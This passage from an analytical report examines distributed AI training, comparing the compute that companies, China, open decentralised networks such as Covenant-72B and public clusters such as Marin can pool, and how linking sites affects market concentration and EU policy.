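He doubts that small sites avoid the problem. In one simulation for San Francisco, two AI sites totalling 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. A modelled 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Regulators may also treat small sites as large. Half of 55 utility pricing plans set the threshold for a large customer at 25 megawatts or less. A new rule in parts of the eastern United States counts related facilities within a mile of each other as one when they total at least 50 megawatts.

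These objections weaken if the sites are far apart and can cut their power use at peak times. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres whose operators are willing to throttle their chips for 22 hours a year. A training method that works with chips available only part of the time would suit such sites well.

Forty sites would be hard to use efficiently for training. At the density of Colossus 2, forty 25-megawatt sites would each hold about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 million in total. But if each site trains its own replica with plain DiLoCo, Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of about 2, which means half the compute is wasted. Exchanging gradients at every step would avoid the penalty but would require dedicated high-capacity fibre to all forty sites. Four 250-megawatt sites would have a penalty of only 1.3 by the same rule, and would still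 be much easier to power than a single campus.

Small sites make more sense for serving users, because each request can go to a different site. Lorica cites a Google demonstration that sent requests to clusters in the United States and Europe with less than 1% overhead.

### China's position

US export controls limit China's access to the best chips, and therefore its total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 alone now has almost 50% more than that. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may involve hundreds of thousands of chips, but probably not the millions needed to close the gap.

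Chinese sites are also smaller. These are four that Epoch AI tracks.

| Site | Company | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | 130,000 |
| Bayin Ulanqab | VNET | 108,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 |
| Wuhu | Huawei | 53,000 |

Horinger draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. Wuhu has three types of Huawei chip and NVIDIA's H20, a weaker chip designed for export to China.

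Domestic production won't fix the shortage soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 NVIDIA will have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would make its total output about 100 times Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of NVIDIA's output.

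Software is also a problem for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. They can still train on domestic chips at a higher cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. If true, this would be good evidence that such chips can handle a large training run, though only within a single cluster.

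China has also been working on links between sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that the Future Network Test Facility, which opened in December 2025, connects computing centres in 40 cities with a claimed 98% of the efficiency of one data centre. Introl is a vendor, and a network efficiency claim is much weaker evidence than a trained model. The 2025 paper *DiLoCoX*, partly from China Mobile, reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbps links.

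Suppose the state ordered the owners of the four sites in the table to train one model together. They have 372,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.9e27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. With four replicas, dividing by the penalty of 1.3 reduces this to about 1.5e27 FLOP. That is three times the compute used to train Grok 4, and more than any of the four sites could do alone. But it is a fifth of what Colossus 2 could do, and the owners would have to turn away their other customers for more than three months. Mixed chips and weaker software would probably reduce the total further.

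### What linking can and cannot make up for

Linking sites can make up for a lack of power in one place, but not for a lack of chips. The most it can deliver is

**useful compute ≈ chips at all sites × share free for the run × share of time not lost to waiting ÷ quality penalty**

so the result can't exceed what the same chips would do in one place.

Linking therefore suits the United States better than China. American companies own most of the world's chips but struggle to get enough power for them in one place. Epoch AI notes that China can already move more than 10 gigawatts over some of its long-distance power lines, so concentrating power is probably a smaller obstacle there than the supply of chips. Linking could still help China pool its chips, because they are spread across many owners.

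Other states can host large sites without gaining control of much compute. Stargate UAE opened in December 2026 with 253,000 H100-equivalents. The Emirati company G42 owns them, but the listed user is OpenAI.

In the table below, single-site figures are the latest available, and totals across sites are for the end of 2025 unless stated otherwise. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals have probably grown severalfold since.

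| Actor | In one site | Across sites | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 1.48 million | About 1.8 million in late 2026, with Colossus 1 | Anthropic and Cursor use much of it |
| OpenAI | 1.02 million, rented | 1.7 million | Serving users takes about half; several landlords |
| Anthropic | 818,000, rented | 1.2 million | Several landlords and three kinds of chip |
| Meta | 770,000 | 2.3 million owned; 1.0 million for its AI lab | Competing uses inside the company |
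| Microsoft | 769,000 | 1.2 million at the linked Fairwater sites in 2026; just under 3.5 million owned | Cloud customers; no named run across both sites |
| Google | 383,000 | 5 million owned; 1.6 million for DeepMind | Cloud customers; many mid-sized sites |
| UAE (G42) | 253,000 | No second large site tracked | OpenAI is the user |
| Mid-sized renter | About 5,000 per lot | About 50,000 for $300 million | Money, then the quality penalty |
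| Chinese companies | 130,000 | About 1 million among all owners | Total supply of chips; mixed hardware and weaker software |

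## Counting the compute that open networks and public projects can pool

A company that links its sites already owns or rents the chips in them. An open network starts with none and has to persuade owners to lend or rent theirs. The number of chips in the world therefore says little about how many a network could use. A realistic count takes five steps:

1. Count the chips that exist.
2. Keep those whose owners would lend or rent them to this particular run.
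3. Keep those in machines with enough memory for their part of the model.
4. Allow for the hours when the machines are unavailable.
5. Subtract what distribution itself wastes.

### From 20 million chips to about 8,000

In its December 2025 article on internet training, Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide. Its later ownership estimates imply about 20 million at the end of 2025. The five largest US owners, SpaceXAI and Chinese companies held all but roughly 4 million of these. The table starts from those 4 million and makes fairly generous assumptions.

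| Step | Assumption | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that exist | End of 2025 | 20 million |
| Outside the biggest owners | As above | 4 million |
| Lent or rented to the run | 5% | 200,000 |
| In machines with enough memory | Half | 100,000 |
| Available at any moment | Half the hours | 50,000 |
| Used in each round | One submission in 1.4, as in Covenant-72B | 36,000 |
| After the quality penalty | 4.3, for 1,800 replicas | 8,300 |

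The penalty in the last row comes from Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo, assuming each replica runs on eight B200s. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, 8,300 H100-equivalents could perform about 4e25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for Grok 4. If the training method carried no penalty, the total would rise to about a third of Grok 4's.

The 5% is the most doubtful assumption, because no network has come close to it. Covenant-72B used about 135 B200s, equivalent to about 340 H100s, or one for every 12,000 of those 4 million.

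Some networks advertise much more capacity. The computing marketplace Gensyn reported the equivalent of over 5,000 H100s when it launched in April 2026, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure. If all that hardware worked on one run for 100 days, it could perform 2.6e25 FLOP, more than 50 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. But chips on a marketplace work on many customers' separate jobs, so anyone organizing a single run would have to outbid those customers.

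### Why totals of home computers mislead

The world has far more home computers than AI servers, so their chips add up to an enormous total. But most of these computers fail at the third step, because a 24 GB graphics card can hold only a small slice of a large model, and a typical home connection is too slow even for methods that split a model into such slices.

Memory size alone is also a poor guide to compute. Long points out that Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, can have 128 GB of memory, while an H100 has 80 GB. But the H100 reads its memory about eight times as fast and does arithmetic dozens of times as fast.

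The 330 contributor nodes that took part in training Pluralis-8B were small machines. Together they performed about 2.6e22 FLOP in 40 days, an average of 7.5e15 FLOP per second. About 15 of Covenant-72B's B200s would have matched them. At the same average rate per node, nearly 40 million such nodes would be needed to match Colossus 2 running at 30% utilisation.

Each of the people who trained Covenant-72B had a server with at least eight B200s. BlockEden.xyz describes them as anonymous miners on home internet connections, and they may have been anonymous, but their hardware makes the training run evidence about small data centres, with very little bearing on home computers.

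### How the main networks find their chips

| Network | Where the chips come from | Largest pre-training run |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Approved partners, with up to 112 H100s at once | INTELLECT-1, 6e22 FLOP |
| Nous Research (Psyche) | Approved partners | Consilience, 2.9e23 FLOP |
| Pluralis | Owners of consumer GPUs | Pluralis-8B, 2.6e22 FLOP |
| Covenant AI | Anyone with eight B200s, paid in tokens | Covenant-72B, 4.8e23 FLOP |

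Prime Intellect later opened INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning to outside contributors, but Pluralis has reached the most people. Snewin reports that Pluralis's Node-0 run used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. In the longer term, the company offers contributors a share in a model that nobody can copy and use without paying.

Covenant AI assembled the most compute by paying contributors in TAO, the currency of the Bittensor blockchain, but fewer peers joined than its training schedule needed. Lidin and colleagues had planned to lower the learning rate steadily. Because of this shortfall, they held it flat for 13,500 steps, about a tenth of the run, to give the network time to get through its data.

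Paying in tokens also exposes a training run to disputes over the currency. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after announcing its model. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network and had cut off payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves denied that he could suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours of the exit announcement, before recovering slightly, and TAO payments for training lost value with it.

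BlockEden.xyz says that after the split, other Bittensor members used public code to restart Covenant's three projects. Covenant AI said it would continue its training work elsewhere. But starting a training run that takes several months is risky on a network that can suddenly lose its main developers.

### No larger run since March 2026

Teutonic is Steeves's replacement for Covenant's training project. *teutonic is live*, from the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, quotes him as saying, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz reported that this trillion-parameter run would take place in May 2026. Teutonic instead spent June to August on a model with 8.6 billion parameters.

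Other groups have trained larger models since Covenant-72B, but only briefly. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer at Chutes, another Bittensor project, demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines connected over the internet. Victor doesn't give a token count. Macrocosmos stopped training its 100-billion-parameter Orion-100B after about two days because of the cost.

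| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 |
| Chutes demonstration | 176 billion | Not given | Unknown |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6e20 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6e22 |
| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Not given | Unknown |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training used about 1/700 as much compute. Macrocosmos itself rented all 48 chips, so the run didn't test whether a network can recruit contributors.

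Teutonic-I is harder to classify. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day contest in which anyone could download the current best model, train it further and submit the result as a challenger. A challenger that predicted text better by a clear margin became the new best model, and its owner received all the payments until someone else won.

The final model averaged 62.3 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B. But the miners chose their own training data, and Dendrite Holdings does not document what it was or whether it overlapped with the benchmark questions. It seems unlikely that the winning versions alone used as much compute as Covenant-72B, because they would have had to train on more than nine trillion tokens in ten weeks.

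The contest also wastes most of its contributors' compute. Only 203 of 2,163 challengers won, and the final model contains none of the losers' training. Teutonic-I is a good argument for using competition to improve small models, but it doesn't pool compute as Covenant-72B did. Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest model, by compute, that an open network has trained.

### The gap with the frontier

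In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. But their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold a year for frontier runs.

If those rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year. The time to close it is

**years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(growth of decentralised runs ÷ growth of frontier runs)**

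For a 1,000-fold gap, this gives log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5 years. (Epoch AI says five and a half, probably because it used unrounded figures.)

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the gap with the largest models is now probably much wider. Developers have not published compute figures for their newest models. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would now use about 5e27 FLOP, **roughly 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B**. Colossus 2 could perform that much computation in about 66 days, so the estimate is at least physically plausible.

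| Growth per year, decentralised and frontier | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap | Time to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times and 5 times | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 times and 5 times | 10 years | 13 years |
| 5 times and 5 times | Never | Never |

These times are for matching the frontier's raw compute. Matching its quality would take longer, because the penalty for using many replicas multiplies the gap. Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes would lengthen the 6.6 years to almost 8.

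The result depends much more on the growth rate than on the gap, and growth seems to have stalled. If growth had continued at 20 times a year, an open network should have beaten Covenant-72B's March 2026 record with a run of about 4e24 FLOP by December, but none has published one. Records rise in jumps, so nine months without such a run are only weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but they don't support a forecast that assumes the old rate.

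Model quality also lags. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been happy to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. He co-founded Anthropic, which is something of a competitor, but the benchmark scores support his assessment.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin

The amount of compute that open networks can gather limits how long they can keep growing fast, and Epoch AI is unsure how large that amount is. To estimate how large a network could become, Epoch looked at two that people had already built.

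The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. It peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP per second, enough for about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. That is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3, and about 40 times that used for Covenant-72B. But roughly 4,000 H100-equivalents could do the same at 30% utilisation, so the largest volunteer project in history was small by the standards of a modern AI company.

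Even this is an optimistic upper limit for what volunteers could provide. Long, who favours decentralised training, describes the March 2020 peak as temporary, and Folding@home's normal capacity was much lower. Its work also suits volunteers better than training does, because each computer can run its own simulation for hours without exchanging data with the others.

Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will build when a network pays them. Epoch AI values the mining machines and their infrastructure at about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, enough for a training run of about 3e27 FLOP, which would still be close to the frontier.

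Long measures Bitcoin by its power use, which averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, and concludes that a single protocol has assembled a hundred times as much computing as any company had. But mining machines cannot train language models, and AI chips cost far more per watt. At the prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, 17 gigawatts of AI chips and buildings would cost about $400 billion. The $30 billion is therefore a better guide to what contributors might invest.

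Bitcoin also has the advantage that anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly, so the network can pay for it automatically. Checking untrusted training work is slower and less certain.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. With longer runs as well, they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as in 2025. (It separately puts the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9e17 FLOP per second, but the run's own figures imply about 7e16, which fits the 30-fold estimate for Folding@home much better.)

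Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of fast growth. That seems too long if the ceilings are fixed, because a network growing 20-fold a year would use up a 50-fold margin in 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold margin in 2.8. The estimate holds only if the ceilings rise fivefold a year, in step with the frontier. Either way, Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up this decade.

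### Donated and public clusters

An open project does not have to be decentralised. Marin, which began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data and experiments as it works, but trains its models on ordinary clusters. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced the training of a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, set up by NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife, donated the compute.

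The run needs about 2.7e24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is more than five times as much as Covenant-72B used. The run uses 792 Blackwell GPUs in 11 racks of 72. Three months would cost about $11 million at the rate Macrocosmos assumes, $50 an hour for eight B200s.

Marin's advantage comes almost entirely from having six times as many chips. Each chip does slightly less useful work per second than those that trained Covenant-72B, probably because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. But an open network would have struggled to train the same model. To hold a full replica, each peer would need 24 to 60 B200s, which few volunteers could supply.

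Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes an earlier Marin model, with 32 billion parameters, that started on leftover chips Google could take back at any time. The project's one full-time worker couldn't keep up with the interruptions and sudden jumps in loss, and the run eventually moved to a stable cluster. Marin now has ten full-time staff. In September 2026, Hall called the new run "almost boringly" smooth, with pre-training due to finish on 1 December.

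Governments can also lend a cluster. The EUROPA consortium of the company Domyn and two Fraunhofer research institutes is preparing a model for the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which requires at least 400 billion parameters and coverage of all 24 official EU languages. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports tests of a model with 952 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, on the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany.

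The consortium raised the speed of each GPU from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second, with each replica spread over 384 GPUs. It has not announced a finished model of this size.

| Project | Chips | Useful FLOP per second, per chip | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | About 135 B200s | 5e14 | 4.8e23, finished |
| Marin 535B | 792 Blackwell GPUs | About 4e14 | 2.7e24, planned total |
| EUROPA test | 384 GH200s per replica | 2.6e14 | 8.5e23 if one replica ran for 100 days |

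At the speed EUROPA reports, a single replica would need nearly 14 months to process the 18 trillion tokens Marin is using. To finish in a reasonable time, the consortium would need several replicas and thousands of GPUs on a machine it shares with hundreds of other projects.

For a project like this, most of the five steps are easy. The chips have enough memory and are connected by a fast network, and a single public body owns them. The open question is how many hours that body will give to one model. A government that wants a large open model can settle this with one decision, while an open network needs a separate agreement with every contributor.

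Neither project reaches the frontier. Marin's run uses about a 200th of the compute used to train Grok 4, and perhaps a 2,000th of what today's largest runs use.

### The case for optimism, and who would pay

Some investors expect open networks to do much better. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that decentralised training is a third competitor alongside the United States and China, and is closing the gap faster than either. He says roughly 80% of US AI start-ups build on open Chinese models, whose developers have no sound way to pay for them, and that networks of contributors could solve this. Brukhman invests in such networks, so he would profit if he were right.

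His claim about speed was fair at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's growth rates. It is harder to defend now because the record for decentralised training has not changed since March 2026, while the frontier has continued to advance.

A more basic problem with the argument about funding is that a network that gives its weights away can't recover its training costs by charging for the model, as a company can, so its contributors are relying on the tokens to keep their value. Training a model with as much compute as Grok 4 would take about 280 million chip-hours at Covenant-72B's speed, which would cost $1.7 billion at Macrocosmos's price. If the network also had to pay for as many unused submissions as Covenant-72B received, the total would be about $2.4 billion, not counting any extra compute to make up for lost quality.

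Long answers that the cost of training hardly matters. Users can easily switch to a better model, so the best one will attract most of the demand and earn back almost any amount spent on training it. But this only helps a network that can train the best model, which would first require more compute than the largest companies have.

Cheap hardware is a more practical hope. Long suggests running chips wherever power is cheap or would go to waste, and Macrocosmos emphasises that a full replica of Orion-100B cost only $20 an hour on old A100s, compared with $50 for a Covenant-72B peer. The lower price makes it easier to join, but it did not make training cheaper per FLOP. Orion-100B's token count and training time of about two days imply roughly 2.3e17 useful FLOP per dollar, compared with about 2.9e17 for Covenant-72B.

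Interruptible chips could change that. Macrocosmos says they cost up to 90% less than reserved ones, and it plans to use them in later runs. The full discount would cut the $1.7 billion bill to $170 million. But the chips are discounted because nobody else wants them at the time, and a frontier-scale run would need hundreds of thousands of them for months. That demand would raise the price, and owners could take the chips back whenever a better-paying customer appeared.

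Open projects may not need to match the frontier. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published in October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center found working alternatives at every level of AI except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, and argued that these alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier. Epoch AI expects open networks to produce larger open models that still trail the best ones. For a group with a few million dollars and no data centre, Covenant-72B and Marin are more realistic examples to follow than Grok 4. Marin, which found one generous owner of compute, has so far produced the larger run of the two.

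## Judging the effect on concentration and competition

"Concentration" in AI can refer to who owns the chips, who can run the largest training job, or who controls the finished model. Distributed training directly affects only the second. Its effect on the other two depends on markets, contracts and public policy.

### Three meanings of concentration

Suppose five companies own all the world's computing power, 100 units in total. The last column uses Epoch AI's rule for the quality penalty, which is 1.37 for five replicas and 1.24 for three.

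| Owner | Share of chips | Largest run at one site | Largest run after linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with five sites of 10 units | 50% | 10 | 37, or 50 with very fast fibre |
| B, with one site of 20 units | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| C, D and E, with one site of 10 units each | 10% each | 10 each | 24 together |

Before linking, B can run the largest job, although A owns more than twice as many chips. Afterwards, with ownership unchanged, A is far ahead, and the three small companies together have overtaken B.

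How much an owner or a group gains depends on how scattered its chips are:

**gain from linking = chips at all sites ÷ chips at the largest site ÷ quality penalty**

This gives 3.7 for A, 2.4 for the group of three and 1 for B. Google is a real company in A's position.

Control of the finished model is a separate matter. If C, D and E agree that only C may use it, C alone controls a model that all three companies paid for. If they publish the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

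The companies that use AI chips are not always the ones that own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a naive illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20%, expand a third faster than the world's total, and use about 80% within five years. Control over the use of chips could therefore become much more concentrated even if companies don't change how they train models.

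### The case that distributed training spreads power

The optimistic argument is that training across scattered machines makes idle and small clusters useful, lets partners pool what they have, and allows places with too little power for a giant site to take part. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument, that networks of small actors can train capable models if developers can break training into pieces that suit consumer machines. The argument depends largely on that condition, and the largest model trained mostly on consumer GPUs has only 8.6 billion parameters.

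Pooling may also give developers access to more data. Kryś and colleagues point out that owners of private conversations or car telemetry are reluctant to hand this data to an AI company, but might train on it locally and share only model updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about countries that want to contribute computing power without sending sensitive data abroad.

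A test by US national laboratories gives this some support. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how four supercomputers jointly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks, using more than 1,700 GPUs from three manufacturers. Each site trained on different kinds of task. The joint model did better than any site's own model, but a fairer comparison would be with a single model trained on all the data in one place.

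Pre-training across public supercomputers has gone less well. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) used a form of DiLoCo on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training with the same number of tokens and steps. By the rule from the section on model quality, closing that gap would take about 3.5 times the compute.

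Part of the gap may come from tuning, because it is several times larger than Charles and colleagues found for models of similar size. A run across Snellius and LUMI took almost 20 hours and produced a worse model than a run of under six hours on Snellius alone. Palanciyan and colleagues call the value of cross-site training "operational rather than competitive". Such training lets researchers combine small allocations of computer time into one run, which is useful to a university with no better option.

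### The case that it strengthens the largest companies

Large companies can also link their sites, and they lose less model quality because they use only a few large replicas. With enough dedicated fibre, they lose none. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer.

The leaders can also adopt any better method that open networks invent, as Kryś and colleagues point out. So far, much of the progress has passed from the leaders to open networks, which have adapted Google's DiLoCo.

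For frontier pre-training, this argument is stronger than the optimistic one. A method that everyone can use gives the biggest advantage to whoever has the most chips in scattered sites, and the largest companies fit that description well. But a pool can increase competition without catching the leader. In the example above, B gains a new rival even as A pulls away from both. Customers who need a good, cheap model rather than the best one would have more choice.

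### Evidence that would favour each side

Another successful multi-site run by a leading company would show that the technology works, but not that it reduces the concentration of power. The observations below would be better evidence on whether it does.

| What to watch | Would favour spreading | Would favour reinforcement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the largest multi-site models | Groups whose members couldn't have done it alone | Companies that already lead | Covenant-72B leads among open networks; no company has named a frontier model pre-trained across distant regions |
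| Largest pooled run compared with the largest run overall | The gap narrows | The gap widens | Probably widening, with no larger pooled run since March |
| Quality penalty with 20 or more sites | Close to zero in large models | Remains substantial | No controlled test at the scale of Covenant-72B |
| Commitments from partners | Several owners reserve machines for months | Partners lend machines only for tests | Public supercomputers have run small joint tests |

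In the example above, removing the quality penalty would raise the three small companies' run from 24 units to 30, but would add nothing to A's 50 if A already has fast fibre.

How far open models lag behind closed ones is a poor measure of how scattered training affects concentration and competition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The best open models come mainly from companies with their own clusters, so the lag mostly reflects how well those companies are doing and whether they still publish their weights.

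### Barriers that linking does not remove

A pool that could match a leading company's training run would still have far less compute than the company. OpenAI's final training runs probably used less than a quarter of its compute in 2025, so a rival of the same size would need at least three times as much compute for experiments and serving users as for final training runs. According to Epoch AI, user demand also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it.

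Revenue widens the gap because it helps a company buy more computing and attract more users. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) cites research that also attributes concentration in AI to scarce high-quality data and competition for skilled staff. Pooling could ease the data shortage if partners bring data that others can't get. It helps less with staffing, because training across different machines and owners takes more engineering than training in one cluster. *Beyond Monoliths* adds that people tend to use one assistant for everything, so a specialised model may struggle to find users even if it is better at its task.

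### What each policy would change

Governments have several ways to help smaller developers, and each removes a different barrier.

| Policy | Barrier it reduces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Cost of chips | Staff, data and the cost of serving users |
| Fast fibre between public sites | Slow links and lost quality | Shortage of chips and waiting times |
| Joint training by several countries | Small national budgets | Disagreement over who controls the model |
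| Fair access terms for cloud customers | Difficulty of renting from several clouds | High prices when chips are scarce |
| Competition enforcement | Takeovers and exclusion by dominant companies | High cost of entering the market |

#### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are public-private computing centres intended for very large models. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows one gigafactory to occupy several sites, in one country or more. An earlier draft, the Council's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), required one consortium to run all the sites as a single technical system with very fast links, and at least one site to be large enough to count as a gigafactory by itself. Such conditions make engineering sense, but they exclude pools made up entirely of small sites.

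W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* (2026) gives the terms of the call for bids that opened in July. Seven projects would share up to €10 billion of public money and attract at least €20 billion of private investment. The EU calls its existing, smaller centres AI factories. In their second phase, four of the new projects would need at least three times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory, and the other three at least four times as many.

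The Council's draft put the largest AI factory at 25,000 chips. On that basis, the seven gigafactories would need at least

4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 chips.

If each were as fast as a B200, the total would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Colossus 2 alone had in November 2026. Newer chips would raise the total, but Colossus 2 and its rivals will have grown by then too.

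Most of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories is uncertain. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027. Member states must at least match both sums. The chips will still be American, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). In October, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reported that the EU had moved the bidding deadline from November to 3 December because it had received no bids.

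The plan would affect the three kinds of concentration differently. Private consortia, rather than public bodies, would own most or all of the chips, because the EU has chosen to buy computing time instead of paying for equipment. Large American cloud companies may become the main early customers, and Open Future points out that services they run there may be exempt from the project's sovereignty conditions. Europe could therefore gain sites but not much control over how they are used.

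A smaller provision in the Council of the EU's draft is the most promising for competition. Projects that win an EU-wide contest to build open frontier models could use the EU's share of computing time for free, and would have to make the models widely available. This would pay for the most expensive input and give others access to the models, whether the winner trained at one site or several.

#### Fibre, queues and cloud contracts

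Fast fibre would let public sites avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality, but it helps little if the sites aren't available at the same time. The four US supercomputers in *From Pilots to Production* had a joint reservation. In a smaller test without a joint reservation, waiting in each site's queue could take longer than the training.

Palanciyan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a projected run on Snellius and LUMI. If LUMI had a 40-hour queue and Snellius were free, Snellius would finish the whole job in 38 hours, before LUMI could start. Public bodies that want to pool their machines should therefore agree on shared reservations before they spend much on fibre.

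Companies that rent from several clouds have a similar problem and must also pay to move data. Palanciyan and colleagues cite measurements in which transfer fees could exceed the price of the rented machines. Rules that capped these fees and let customers combine reservations from rival clouds would make scattered batches of machines more useful. They would not increase the supply of chips, though, and Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

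#### Mergers and joint national projects

Competition enforcement matters most for the ownership of chips and companies. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a downturn unless regulators act first. A crash could also make chips cheap enough for universities and small firms to buy, so the outcome would depend partly on which sales regulators allowed. Regulators would also have to examine pools, because an agreement between rivals to train together could become an agreement not to compete.

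Joint training by governments could itself concentrate power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied countries and companies that would get most advanced chips first and run most frontier training. It acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, but argues that rising costs are already reducing the number. More countries would have a say in that project, but customers would have fewer independent developers to choose from.

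### Who decides in a pooled project

Partners who contribute chips to a training run have to agree on who chooses the training data, who may use or sell the weights, and whether to publish them, because contributing chips does not automatically give a partner any rights over the model. The technical design of the run affects how easily they can enforce the agreement.

| Design | Who holds a full copy | What a departing partner could take |
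|---|---|---|
| A full replica at each site, as in DiLoCo | Every partner | The latest shared model |
| Layers split among contributors, as in Pluralis's system | No ordinary contributor | A few layers, which are useless alone |
| One shared cluster | The operator | Nothing, unless the contract provides a copy |

When each site holds a full copy of the model, a site can leave the training run with little technical difficulty. In a 24-hour test by Palanciyan and colleagues, sites left four times without stopping the run. Each departure lost only the unfinished work on a small part of the data, which the system then gave to other sites. The system reassigned about 1.2% of the data blocks this way, and none was lost or used twice.

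Letting partners leave easily protects small ones, but it can also tempt a partner to leave near the end of a run with an almost finished model and avoid paying for the last few weeks. Partners could discourage this by giving full rights to the final model only to those who complete their share, while letting anyone who leaves early keep an older version for research. A country that contributes sensitive data should settle the terms before training starts, because leaving later would not remove what the model had already learned from that data.

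Voting rights are harder to agree on. Under the Council of the EU's draft, public bodies receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. That divides machine time fairly, but if votes on the model were divided the same way, the largest contributor could outvote everyone else. Partners could require a larger majority for a few important decisions, such as changing the licence or admitting a new member.

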